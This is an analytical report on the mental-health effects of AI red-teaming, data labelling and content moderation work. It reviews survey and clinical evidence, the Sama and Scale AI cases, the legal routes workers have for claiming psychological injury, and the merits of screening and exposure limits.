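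Recruitment could have made the measured reactions milder or stronger. Kim and colleagues turned away people with signs of trauma, which probably excluded some who would have reacted worst, but they also chose people whom the stereotypes had already bothered, which probably included more who would react strongly. A company that assigned staff to test for slurs without asking about their history might see more severe reactions in a few people and milder ones in most.

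Some participants said that succeeding hurt, but the reported correlations don't show that the most successful testers suffered most. Kim and colleagues write that the correlations point to a tension between exposing bias and participants' well-being, which goes somewhat further than their results support. People who found the task more frustrating had a larger rise in negative affect (0.54), and those who felt they had tried harder tended to lose more individual self-esteem (−0.58), but someone who keeps failing may also be frustrated and try hard. The number of successful attacks was correlated with sensitivity to bias, which isn't a measure of distress.

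### Anthropic's questionnaire

The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, in which Ganguli and colleagues concluded from surveys and informal feedback that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the survey figures they published cover only the small group who reviewed transcripts, not the workers who carried out the attacks.

The researchers received 49 responses from a pool of 15 reviewers, so some reviewers must have answered more than once. In each response, reviewers rated how strongly the work they had just done made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average rating was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for both "ashamed" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile".

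The positive ratings were not high either. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, and "inspired" averaged 0.92, both below the middle of the scale. The ratings alone suggest that reviewers felt little. The evidence that they enjoyed the tasks is in their written comments, where one reviewer called them "so fun".

Low averages could also hide a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points. Fifteen responses of 1 would produce that total, and so would three responses of 4 and one of 3, with all the others at zero. The published averages therefore can't show whether many people were slightly upset or the work seriously upset somebody several times.

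The reviewers reported little distress, which is somewhat encouraging because Ganguli and colleagues had expected reviewing to be the riskier task. But reviewers also had better conditions than most attackers. Anthropic paid them by the hour and gave them daily contact with the researchers, so their answers reflect how people felt about a carefully managed version of the work.

### Why the results point in different directions

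Anthropic's reviewers reported almost no distress, while most of Kim and colleagues' participants probably became more distressed in under an hour. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because a rise in distress can be consistent across participants but small. People can also feel enjoyment and distress together, and positive affect did not fall in the Korean experiment. Still, the results might differ for at least three other reasons.

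Crowdworkers are a self-selected group, because those who dislike a task can stop doing it and then no longer receive questionnaires about it. Those who remain enjoy the task or can at least tolerate it. Ganguli and colleagues also chose their reviewers from workers they had a closer relationship with. By contrast, Kim and colleagues recruited people for a single session, which left little time to drop out, and only one asked to stop early. Employees are somewhere in between, since leaving a job is harder than skipping an online task.

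The tasks also differed. Anthropic's reviewers read conversations on many subjects and could avoid the ones they disliked, while the Korean participants had to work with conversations about themselves. The Korean participants also used much more fluent chatbots than existed in 2022, and many of them judged a reply more harmful when it sounded realistic and human. A reviewer who felt nothing when a clumsy model insulted strangers might still be hurt by a convincing insult to their own family.

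Reviewers may also have been reluctant to complain to the people who paid them. The researchers sent the questionnaire through the same shared workplace chat, a Slack channel, that they used to give instructions and answer questions. They removed names from the responses, but a worker in a group of 15 might not have trusted this to keep them anonymous. Ganguli and colleagues quote the comment "Happy to do more of these" as evidence of enjoyment, but somebody who needed the money might also have written it.

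Kim and colleagues also paid their participants, but they had no further work to offer and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early, so participants had less reason to hide distress. If anything, people who know a study is about psychological harm may look for harm in themselves. Zhang and colleagues made their survey anonymous and asked respondents not to identify their employers, which should have made it easier to be candid, although companies had forwarded the invitation.

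Nobody can tell from these studies how much each explanation contributes, because the studies differ in all three ways at once. The simplest improvement would be for someone outside the company to run the survey and include people who have quit. If former testers were no worse off than current ones, self-selection would be a much less convincing explanation for the good results.

### Surveys of content moderators

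There is more research on moderators, but it is fairly new. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) finds only a few recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and little agreement on what to measure. Their results are hard to combine because what one team calls "distress" another may call "secondary trauma" or "depression".

Two surveys are unusually easy to compare because they used the same measures. Spence and colleagues published the earlier one, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which Pendse and colleagues rely on in their argument about red-teamers. Spence's team recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and respondents could pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started, 188 completed the questions on psychological distress and 167 finished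 the survey.

On the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, 53.0% scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, 47.6% reached a score associated with clinical depression, and 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range. Everyone in the last group is also in the other two, so the percentages cannot be added together. None of the figures is a rate of diagnosed illness or of PTSD.

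An open online survey may attract people who are unhappy with their job, and nobody can check that every respondent is a moderator. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, dealt with these problems by surveying moderators at a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 200 moderators worked there, and 160 took part.

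| | Earlier survey | 2025 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Moderate-to-severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low well-being | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was less common at the company, perhaps because unhappy moderators had been keener to answer the open survey. But the difference could also reflect where the moderators lived, since most of the company's moderators lived in Asia, while the largest group in the earlier survey lived in Europe. Company staff also distributed the survey link, so some moderators may have played down their symptoms despite the promise of anonymity. Moderators who worried about the confidentiality of the company's well-being service were considerably more distressed than those who did not, and they may also be the least willing to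 answer a survey frankly. The true rate at the company could therefore be higher than 24%.

In both surveys, daily exposure was associated with more distress and more secondary trauma, but not with lower well-being. In the 2025 survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10, which runs from 0 to 40, than those who saw it less than once a month, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The two less exposed groups therefore scored almost the same, as they did on secondary trauma. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but it looks more like a threshold at daily exposure.

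If red-teaming works in the same way, occasional testing could be fairly safe and daily testing much less so. But the researchers measured exposure by asking moderators how often they saw something distressing. A person who is already anxious or exhausted will probably find more of the same material distressing and so report more exposure. Some of the association could therefore come from distress increasing reported exposure, and a survey that takes all its measurements at one time can't rule this out.

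In the earlier survey, moderators' distress was also linked to their working conditions. Moderators had lower distress if they talked to colleagues about difficult content or received feedback on how their work helped users, and higher distress if they felt bad about taking breaks. When Spence and colleagues included these three factors in their analysis, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant.

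They added support to their statistical model as a separate influence on distress, and they interpret the result as evidence that good colleagues and feedback soften the effect of exposure. That may be right, but they did not compare the effect of exposure in moderators with and without support, which would be needed to show it. They also point out that feeling bad about breaks may be a symptom of distress. Adjusting for a symptom can make a real cause seem to disappear.

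Half of the 89 people in the 2025 survey who had moved from customer support to moderation said the change had improved their well-being. Comparing moderators with the general population can therefore exaggerate the harm of moderation, because many of them would otherwise have another stressful job.

### What happens when clinicians do the measuring

All the surveys so far rely on self-reported symptoms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also used clinical interviews, and the results were quite different.

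Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On a standard PTSD questionnaire, 26% scored above the cut-off for a probable diagnosis. Among the 90 who reported the kind of trauma that a PTSD diagnosis requires, the figure was 48%. About 49% of all 166 moderators scored in the range for probable depression.

They then studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support and did not expect to see disturbing content. On the questionnaire, five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD, again about 26%. When trained interviewers assessed the same 19, only one met the criteria for PTSD.

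The same people took both tests, so chance in who took part can't explain this difference. Questionnaires of this kind are good at finding people who might be ill, but they also pick up people whose poor sleep, low mood and tension have other causes. An interviewer can ask what the symptoms are about. "26% have PTSD" would therefore be a bad summary of the questionnaire results, and applying it to red-teamers would be even less justified. The other four may still have been unwell, since the interviews found a current mood disorder in three of the 19, compared with none of the 26 in the comparison group.

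The interviews show how much a PTSD rate can depend on the instrument. They don't prove that PTSD is rare among moderators, because one case in 19 is compatible with true rates from close to zero up to about 26%.

Moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than the other workers in the interviews, with an effect size of 1.50, but the groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire. This discrepancy may be partly due to the interview procedure. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma: all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 other workers. This made it difficult for most of the comparison group to score above zero, and almost all of them scored zero.

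The result that seems to matter most for red-teamers is that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict their PTSD or depression scores in either sample. Red-teamers' shorter exposure might therefore protect them less than it appears to. But most moderators in the study worked with such content for about four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers had imposed limits. The study can't show what eight hours a day would do if nobody in it worked that long. Gauthier and colleagues make this point and expect that a stronger relationship could appear at higher levels of exposure.

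This also makes their findings easier to reconcile with the other two surveys. People's jobs mostly determine how many hours they spend on a queue of potentially distressing content, but how often they see something distressing depends partly on how they react to it. Those reactions should be more closely related to symptoms than hours are.

Negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" and avoidant coping (dealing with stress by denial, distraction or drinking) were among the things that did predict symptoms. Both also predicted worse PTSD symptoms three months later. However, someone who often thinks "I am a failure" may already be depressed, so the measure of negative thoughts partly overlaps with the depression it was used to predict. The three-month analyses also did not adjust for how ill people were at the start, so it is unclear whether the thoughts and coping habits came before the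 symptoms.

In the international sample, moderators who had told more people about some aspect of their work had lower PTSD and depression scores. This agrees with what Spence and colleagues found about talking to coworkers, but both findings are only correlations. The association was not statistically significant in the smaller American group.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that a similar combination of repeated exposure, pressure and poor support could harm red-teamers, but they did not study any. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis. The data were collected between 2021 and 2024, so the pandemic may have affected some people's mental health. The researchers assessed moderators only after they had started the job. More than half of the Seattle moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, but for some,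 this may have been long before they became moderators.

In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a severe case, a 35-year-old woman who came to their psychiatric clinic in Barcelona with PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had no psychiatric history. Her work had included images of sexual assault and paedophilia, and for a year she had had daily panic attacks, insomnia, vivid nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety. The illness interfered with her work, and most of her symptoms persisted despite therapy and an antidepressant.

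The moderator had no earlier illness and her fears closely matched the material, so the job is a likely cause. The case shows that material seen only on a screen can make someone seriously ill, at least when it is visual and the exposure lasts years. It can't show how often this happens, because doctors don't publish reports about moderators who never come to the clinic.

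## Contract workers and claims of psychological injury

A tester's contract affects how easily they can stop reading disturbing material and who pays if it makes them ill. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, classifies Sama as an outsourcing firm and Scale AI as a crowdwork platform. Workers for both companies say the job damaged their mental health.

### Pay, time limits and refusing a task

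Much of the evidence about working conditions in the United States comes from a survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour. They did many kinds of data work, including rating chatbots' answers, and some had red-teamed models.

A former worker on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, described "adversarial probing" tasks that paid nothing if the worker could not get the model to misbehave within two hours. Independent contractors in the survey had a median rate of $20.50 an hour. At that rate, someone who needed the full two hours each time and succeeded in half the tasks would average $10.25 an hour.

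Such terms could make exposure more harmful. Time spent recovering from an upsetting reply counts against the worker's time limit, and someone with 20 minutes left has a financial reason to try a crueller prompt. As models become harder to break, more of this work could go unpaid.

Workers who refuse disturbing material can also lose income or their jobs. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would be fired if they did not sign. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus said that after opting out "I might not be working at all", because there might be no other tasks. Another contractor, whose queue included suicide and child sexual abuse, said that workers had to ask a team lead before leaving an upsetting task. A signature given under these conditions is poor evidence that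 a worker is willing to do the work, though an employer might still use it in court to argue that the worker knew the risks.

About 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support. Only 1%, which would be one or two people, had a limit on their time with sensitive content. When CWA asked what benefits they wanted, 63% chose paid wellness time and 35% chose the ability to opt out, which may mean that many would rather do the work under better conditions than lose it.

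About a third of respondents reported a disability, and some valued the job because they could do it from home. One worker with complex PTSD said that sensitive tasks harmed their well-being but that they could lose the job for complaining. If data work attracts people who are already ill, a survey could find high rates of illness even if the work caused none of it. But disturbing material may also hurt these workers most.

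CWA is trying to unionise data workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond to its survey. Some of the report's numbers are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. An error of that size would not change the finding that most respondents had no support, but the survey can't be used to estimate how common lack of support is among red-teamers.

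Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) can make a bad job harder to leave. One worker told CWA that NDAs prevented them from describing their work in detail on a résumé. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, finds that NDAs routinely prevent data workers from reporting harm or seeking redress. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), which draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, also describes NDAs silencing workers. An NDA may not legally prevent someone from claiming compensation for an injury, but a worker who can't afford a lawyer may never learn this.

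Permanent staff who are expected to stay may be exposed to more harmful material. The managers in Ren and colleagues' interviews gave pornography testing to women partly because women seemed less likely to quit. If other companies do the same, the worst material will go to the people who stay longest.

Employees can also have too much to review. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman used to feel that she was reading people's diaries for a living.

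This is evidence of an excessive workload, not of illness. But unlike red-teamers, these reviewers worry that the real person who wrote a message may come to harm before anyone reads it. OpenAI still gives people this responsibility. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that may alert a friend or relative when automated systems and trained reviewers identify a user who could be in trouble.

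### The Sama workers in Kenya

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya. Around three dozen people in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers read harmful text but did not have to elicit it from a model.

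Perrigo investigated the project for TIME in January 2023. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four of the workers, who remained anonymous for fear of losing their livelihoods. Sama disputed much of what he found.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
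| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. The workers' figures work out to between two and four minutes per passage, and Sama's to nearly eight. The quota may also help explain the dispute about counselling, because the workers said that pressure to be productive made sessions rare. Therapists could have been available, as Sama said, to workers who had no time to see them.

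All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about bestiality and called the experience "torture". Their accounts are consistent with one another, but four people are too few to estimate how many of their colleagues felt the same, and the article reports no clinical assessments.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure, and let them refuse work without penalty. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and senior staff. If the workers' accounts are right, OpenAI was relying on protections that were largely missing.

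In February 2022, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened them. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said it cancelled because of the request for illegal images, but workers said managers had also mentioned bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's Facebook moderators.

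The cancellation protected the labellers from the material but cost them money. The most junior earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, which made up 29% of the total. Most of the team moved to work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project had been "a way to provide for our families". Taking people off harmful work may therefore leave them worse off overall unless the employer also protects their pay.

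In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work. Later that year, former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment. Similar complaints have continued. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP report, quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who described spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without any mental health support. By then, data workers from Kenya to Colombia were campaigning for better pay and conditions.

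### Schuster v. Scale AI

The lawsuit *Schuster v. Scale AI* raises the question of whether a company is legally responsible when conversations with a chatbot make a worker ill. Contractors known as "taskers" filed it on 17 January 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and they want to represent others who did the same work.

According to a summary by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, the taskers allege in their complaint that they had to enter and monitor material about suicidal thoughts, predation, child sexual assault and violence. Some say they spent hours in traumatic conversations that demanded their complete attention, because the AI kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. They say they developed PTSD, depression and anxiety, and that they received too little warning, support or protection.

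If these allegations are true, the taskers had to write some of the disturbing material themselves and keep the conversation going, so their work was much closer than the Sama workers' to what Pendse and colleagues call interactional labour.

Scale disputed the claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a 2026 article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The article describes the settlement of a separate wage case but reports no ruling or settlement on psychological injury. Neither law firm describes a court finding that the work harmed the taskers.

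The taskers are suing for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law. To prove negligence, they must show that Scale owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby injured them.

Whether Scale owed the taskers a duty depends partly on how much control it had and whether it could have foreseen the danger. Foreseeability may be fairly easy to show, since moderators had been suing over similar injuries for years. Scale could reply that independent contractors are responsible for how they do their work.

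To show a breach, the taskers would have to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have done more. Anthropic's 2022 study could help them because its crowdworkers received specific warnings and could avoid topics they disliked. A company would find it hard to argue that such precautions were impractical three years later.

Causation may be the hardest part of a claim to prove. Each tasker would need evidence that the work was a substantial cause of their own illness, which a survey of other workers cannot provide. Symptom questionnaires might not be enough either, because few of the Seattle moderators studied by Gauthier and colleagues had PTSD when clinicians interviewed them. An earlier illness would not rule out a claim, because US courts generally hold defendants responsible for making an existing condition worse. But it would give the two sides more to argue about, and differences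 in medical history make it harder for a few plaintiffs to represent everyone.

California courts generally require plaintiffs to show serious emotional distress when negligence has caused no physical injury. PTSD or severe depression would probably qualify. The taskers also allege moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the harm done when an organisation fails to protect people who depend on it. Neither is a psychiatric diagnosis, so they may be more useful for explaining how an illness arose than as injuries in their own right.

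Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court could order Scale to stop an unfair practice or repay what it took, but it could not order compensation for PTSD. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

### Contractor status and arbitration

California employees who are injured at work can usually claim workers' compensation, which covers treatment and part of their lost wages without proof of negligence. In exchange, they generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. Independent contractors have no such insurance but can sue. A contractor who develops PTSD may therefore have to pay for treatment while waiting years for a verdict, although the damages could be larger than workers' compensation benefits.

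Employees do not always get compensation for psychological injuries either. California normally requires a diagnosis, at least six months in the job, and proof that work was the main cause. Data workers often change jobs too quickly to meet the six-month requirement comfortably. Respondents to CWA's survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year.

If taskers successfully argue that Scale should have treated them as employees, Scale could respond that workers' compensation is their only remedy for psychological injury. However, California law still allows employees to sue an employer that failed to insure them.

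In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco state court in December 2024, a former worker argued that Scale had misclassified its workforce as contractors. California's "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, a company must prove that it does not control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale sells labelled data, so it would have had trouble showing that labelling data falls outside its usual business.

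Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and the court gave preliminary approval. King & Siegel see the settlement as a sign of how difficult the test is for companies like Scale. But the case was about wages and expenses, so the payment is not evidence that the work made anyone ill.

Other wage cases may affect people who red-team for a living. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by lawyers for the workers, describes a similar suit against Surge AI, another data company, and lists eliciting harmful responses among such workers' tasks. Government enforcement has been less active. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale in May 2025, on the same day another former worker sued the company.

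An arbitration clause can keep cases like these out of court by sending disputes to a private arbitrator. It often also forbids workers to bring claims as a group, a restriction the US Supreme Court allowed in employment contracts in 2018. A tasker might then have to pay for a psychiatric expert alone to pursue a claim over a job that had paid a few hundred dollars. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so even a worker who won might not be able to warn others, and the decision would set no precedent.

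### Lawsuits by content moderators

Moderators have been more successful than testers at getting compensation for psychological injuries. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by US moderators who had worked for its contractors. The settlement covered about 11,000 people, an average of less than $5,000 each before legal fees. Every moderator could receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim more. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case never went to trial, the moderators did not have to prove that the work had caused their illnesses.

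A later case concerns whether a technology company is responsible for its contractors' employees. Two outsourced moderators sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for negligence and unfair competition. They said that graphic videos often appeared in queues that were not supposed to contain them, and that ByteDance's strict productivity standards made the harm worse. ByteDance replied that it was not liable for injuries that workers' compensation covered, and that the moderators had not accused it of preventing their employers from protecting them.

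Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the unfair competition claim but let the negligence claim go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that ByteDance had harmed anyone, though it suggests that outsourcing will not always protect a client from a negligence suit.

Under California law, a company that hires a contractor is usually not liable for injuries to the contractor's staff unless it kept some control over the work and its use of that control contributed to the injury. An AI company that sets red-teamers' topics and quotas would therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that leaves those decisions to the contractor. OpenAI's statement that it set no targets at Sama would help it under a rule like this. The same rule also gives clients a reason to stay out of workers' safety.

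Kenyan moderators have also sued Meta, Facebook's owner. CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's reporting on Sama with prompting a lawsuit against Facebook and a successful vote to unionize. In 2023, more than 180 moderators filed another case after losing their jobs. They allege unfair dismissal as well as psychological harm, so they could win without the court accepting the medical claims.

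Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue it there. A doctor's diagnoses of PTSD in more than 140 of them became public that December. These were clinical assessments, but the moderators' side had submitted them and Meta had not yet answered them at trial.

The American moderators received a settlement within two years of suing, whereas the Kenyans needed more than two years to establish that they could sue Meta. A red-teamer in Nairobi who tests a model for a company in San Francisco could face the same delay before any court considered whether the work had harmed their health.

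## Screening, exposure limits and psychological support

Employers can try to protect testers before, during and after exposure to harmful material. Researchers have tested few of these measures on red-teamers. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, or from members of the public who did a moderator's job for half an hour.

### Warnings, consent and choice of topics

A warning lets people turn down work they expect to harm them. Kim and colleagues warned participants three times. The recruitment notice mentioned offensive content about applicants' education, applicants agreed to this risk when they enrolled, and a researcher went through the consent form aloud just before the session. Ganguli and colleagues put specific warnings in the task instructions and encouraged workers to choose subjects within their tolerance for risk.

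Neither study had a group that received no warning, so we can't tell whether the warnings reduced distress. There is still good reason to warn people, because they need to know what a job involves before they can agree to it.

Pendse and colleagues suggest fuller preparation, based on advice to journalists who handle violent footage. The journalist first asks someone who has worked with similar material what it looks and sounds like and which parts people find worst, and then imagines coping well with it. A red-teamer could have the same conversation with a colleague who has tested for the same harm. The advice comes from professional experience, and Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of it.

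Training might also help testers keep some distance from what a model writes. Kim and colleagues gave participants a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, but some still took the chatbot's insults as a sign of what society secretly thought. The researchers recommend teaching testers more about how models produce harmful text. They cite earlier research in which people who already knew about bias in technology suffered less when they encountered it.

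Consent also depends on what happens to people who refuse. Some data workers in CWA's survey expected to lose their jobs if they didn't sign a consent form, so a clearer warning would have changed little for them.

Letting testers choose their topics can leave gaps in coverage. If every tester declines to work on sexual violence, the company must either assign it to someone or release a model that nobody has tested for it. Anthropic could let 324 crowdworkers follow their preferences and still cover many subjects, but a team of six probably could not, and the worst subjects may go to whoever finds it hardest to refuse.

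### Questionnaires for applicants

Some organisations try to identify, before the work starts, people it is likely to harm. Kim and colleagues used a Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about people's reactions to a stressful event. They looked at the questions on hyperarousal, which in their study covered disturbed sleep, emotional numbness, hypervigilance and dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings). They turned away anyone who reported any of these symptoms and gave them information about counselling.

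The screening rule was strict, but it excluded only seven of the 117 people who had expressed interest. Poor sleep is common, so some applicants may have hidden their symptoms in order to take part. Five of the 20 people who took part still reacted in ways that worried the researchers, so screening didn't remove all the risk. Nobody knows how the seven would have reacted, so the study can't show that excluding them prevented any harm.

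A questionnaire about current symptoms may be enough for a single research session, but an employer who hires people for years needs to know how they will cope later. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs content moderators, developed a screener called CARES for this purpose. *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* (Torralba, Savio and colleagues, 2023) describes its development.

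Researchers wrote 187 questions, kept the 75 they all agreed on, and gave them to people applying for moderation jobs in the Philippines. They then analysed which answers tended to go together and ended up with 67 questions that produce three scores. Psychological Perseverance and Agility covers staying calm and adapting. Rumination and Emotional Lingering covers dwelling on worries and being easily overwhelmed. Expressiveness and Sociability covers sharing one's feelings.

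Over three rounds of testing, 4,839 applicants took CARES. Their answers were fairly consistent and agreed with their answers to existing questionnaires on resilience and worry. The testing did not show whether the scores predicted how anyone would cope with the job. Torralba and colleagues wrote that this needed to be established before employers used CARES to hire.

de Villa, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, tried to do so. Most of them also worked for TaskUs. They took 336 moderators who had completed CARES as applicants and compared their scores with well-being surveys that the company ran every six months. The surveys were voluntary, and the average moderator had answered between two and three of them.

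Rumination was the most consistent predictor. Moderators who scored one standard deviation higher on it as applicants later scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher on secondary traumatic stress, 0.30 higher on general stress and 0.31 higher on burnout. These effects are modest. Expressiveness did not significantly predict any of the three.

CARES scores and time in the job together explained 29% of the differences between people in resilience but only 10% of those in secondary traumatic stress, the outcome that matters most here. The 10% excludes changes within the same person between surveys, which made up about half of the variation in secondary traumatic stress, so the two factors explained roughly 5% of the total.

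De Villa and colleagues' better result for resilience may partly reflect people describing themselves in the same way twice. CARES and the resilience questionnaire contain similar questions about the person answering, and in Torralba and colleagues' study the perseverance score correlated at 0.62 with the resilience questionnaire.

The sample included only people whom TaskUs had hired and who still worked there when it surveyed them. It therefore excludes anyone who became ill and left before a survey, although these are the people it is most important for a screening test to identify. The paper also reports 258 moderators with almost five years in the job, which is puzzling because applicants took the test between December 2021 and October 2023 and the paper came out in February 2026.

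The company's papers also give different impressions of how it has used the test. De Villa and colleagues say that applicants took CARES voluntarily for research and that taking part did not affect their chances of being hired, but they later mention people who "did not pass the screener". In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators engaged in resilience*, a study of the company's training programme, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) write that TaskUs uses the screener in hiring all its moderators. Applicants have less reason to be honest when their answers affect whether they are hired, and anyone who wants the job can guess how to respond to "I am able to remain calm following any stressful situation".

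### Who a screening test turns away

CARES has no pass mark yet, so nobody can say how many people it would wrongly reject, but the number could be large. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and that the work would make 100 of them ill. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correctly flag 80 of those 100, but it would also wrongly flag 180 of the other 900.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
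| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Passed | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the employer hires only from the 740 who pass, the share of vulnerable people falls from 10% to under 3%. But 180 of the 260 flagged applicants, or 69%, would have been fine. False alarms are this common because most applicants aren't vulnerable, so even a small error rate among them flags many people. Twenty vulnerable applicants also pass, and a manager who trusts the test may give them less attention.

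CARES appears to be much less accurate than a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Suppose that the test predicted later trauma symptoms only as well as the rumination score did, and that test scores and symptoms both followed a bell curve. Flagging the 260 highest scorers would then identify about 41 of the 100 people with the worst symptoms, compared with 26 if the employer picked 260 names at random. The other 219 people flagged would be false alarms. The test might do somewhat better among all applicants, because they probably vary more than the people who get hired.

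The 180 people in the example would lose a job because of an illness they were never going to get. They might not find out why, and they could hardly prove that they would have coped. People with a history of depression or anxiety might be especially likely to score badly, even if they had recovered and knew how to look after themselves. Employment law already restricts what companies can ask, which is why Torralba and colleagues could not include diagnostic questions about past trauma.

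Screening can also make a red team worse at its job, because testers who don't dwell on upsetting things may miss more of them. Kim and colleagues wanted people who had been hurt by stereotypes because they notice things that outsiders miss, but those experiences could also make them more likely to fail a psychological test. Somebody who has recovered from an eating disorder might recognise dangerous dieting advice that a colleague without that history would approve.

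Using the test to decide who gets extra help would be fairer. A flagged tester could talk to a psychologist, be given different subjects, or have more frequent check-ins. The 180 people flagged by mistake would then lose an hour instead of a job. De Villa and colleagues also see CARES as a guide to what training people need. Testers would have to believe that honest answers won't be held against them, which probably means giving the test after hiring and keeping the results from managers.

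### Time limits, rotation and opt-outs

Kim and colleagues limited participants to a single 45-minute session. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress over a video call and were ready to end the session. This monitoring would be expensive for a company with hundreds of testers, and Kim and colleagues say it was feasible mainly because their study was small.

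Pendse and colleagues describe a checklist that journalists use to monitor their own stress, called BEEP for behaviour, emotions, existential thinking and physicality. A journalist writes down in advance how stress tends to affect them in each area. For example, they might drink more, cry easily, doubt the point of journalism or feel sick. When they notice these signs, they cut back on violent material. The method allows for differences between people, but it only helps those who are free to cut back.

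No study has established a safe number of hours for red-teaming. Surveys of moderators have produced conflicting results on whether exposure predicts symptoms at all. The answer affects how much testers would benefit from rotation, in which they take turns with the worst material. If harm is proportional to exposure, sharing the work between two people halves the harm to each but leaves the total unchanged. If harm mostly appears with daily exposure, as Spence and DeMarco's results suggest, rotation could prevent a lot of it.

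Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments for a different reason, hoping that variety will protect red-teamers from compassion fatigue. Alternating between hate speech and privacy leaks could also reduce a red-teamer's exposure to distressing content, but alternating between hate speech and self-harm would not.

What people do in their breaks might matter too. Pendse and colleagues suggest reminding red-teamers of the creative and positive things people make with AI. Savio and colleagues describe a study in which Cook and colleagues tried something similar with moderators, showing them cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. Cook and colleagues thought that years of exposure might have given them compassion fatigue that cheerful pictures could not relieve.

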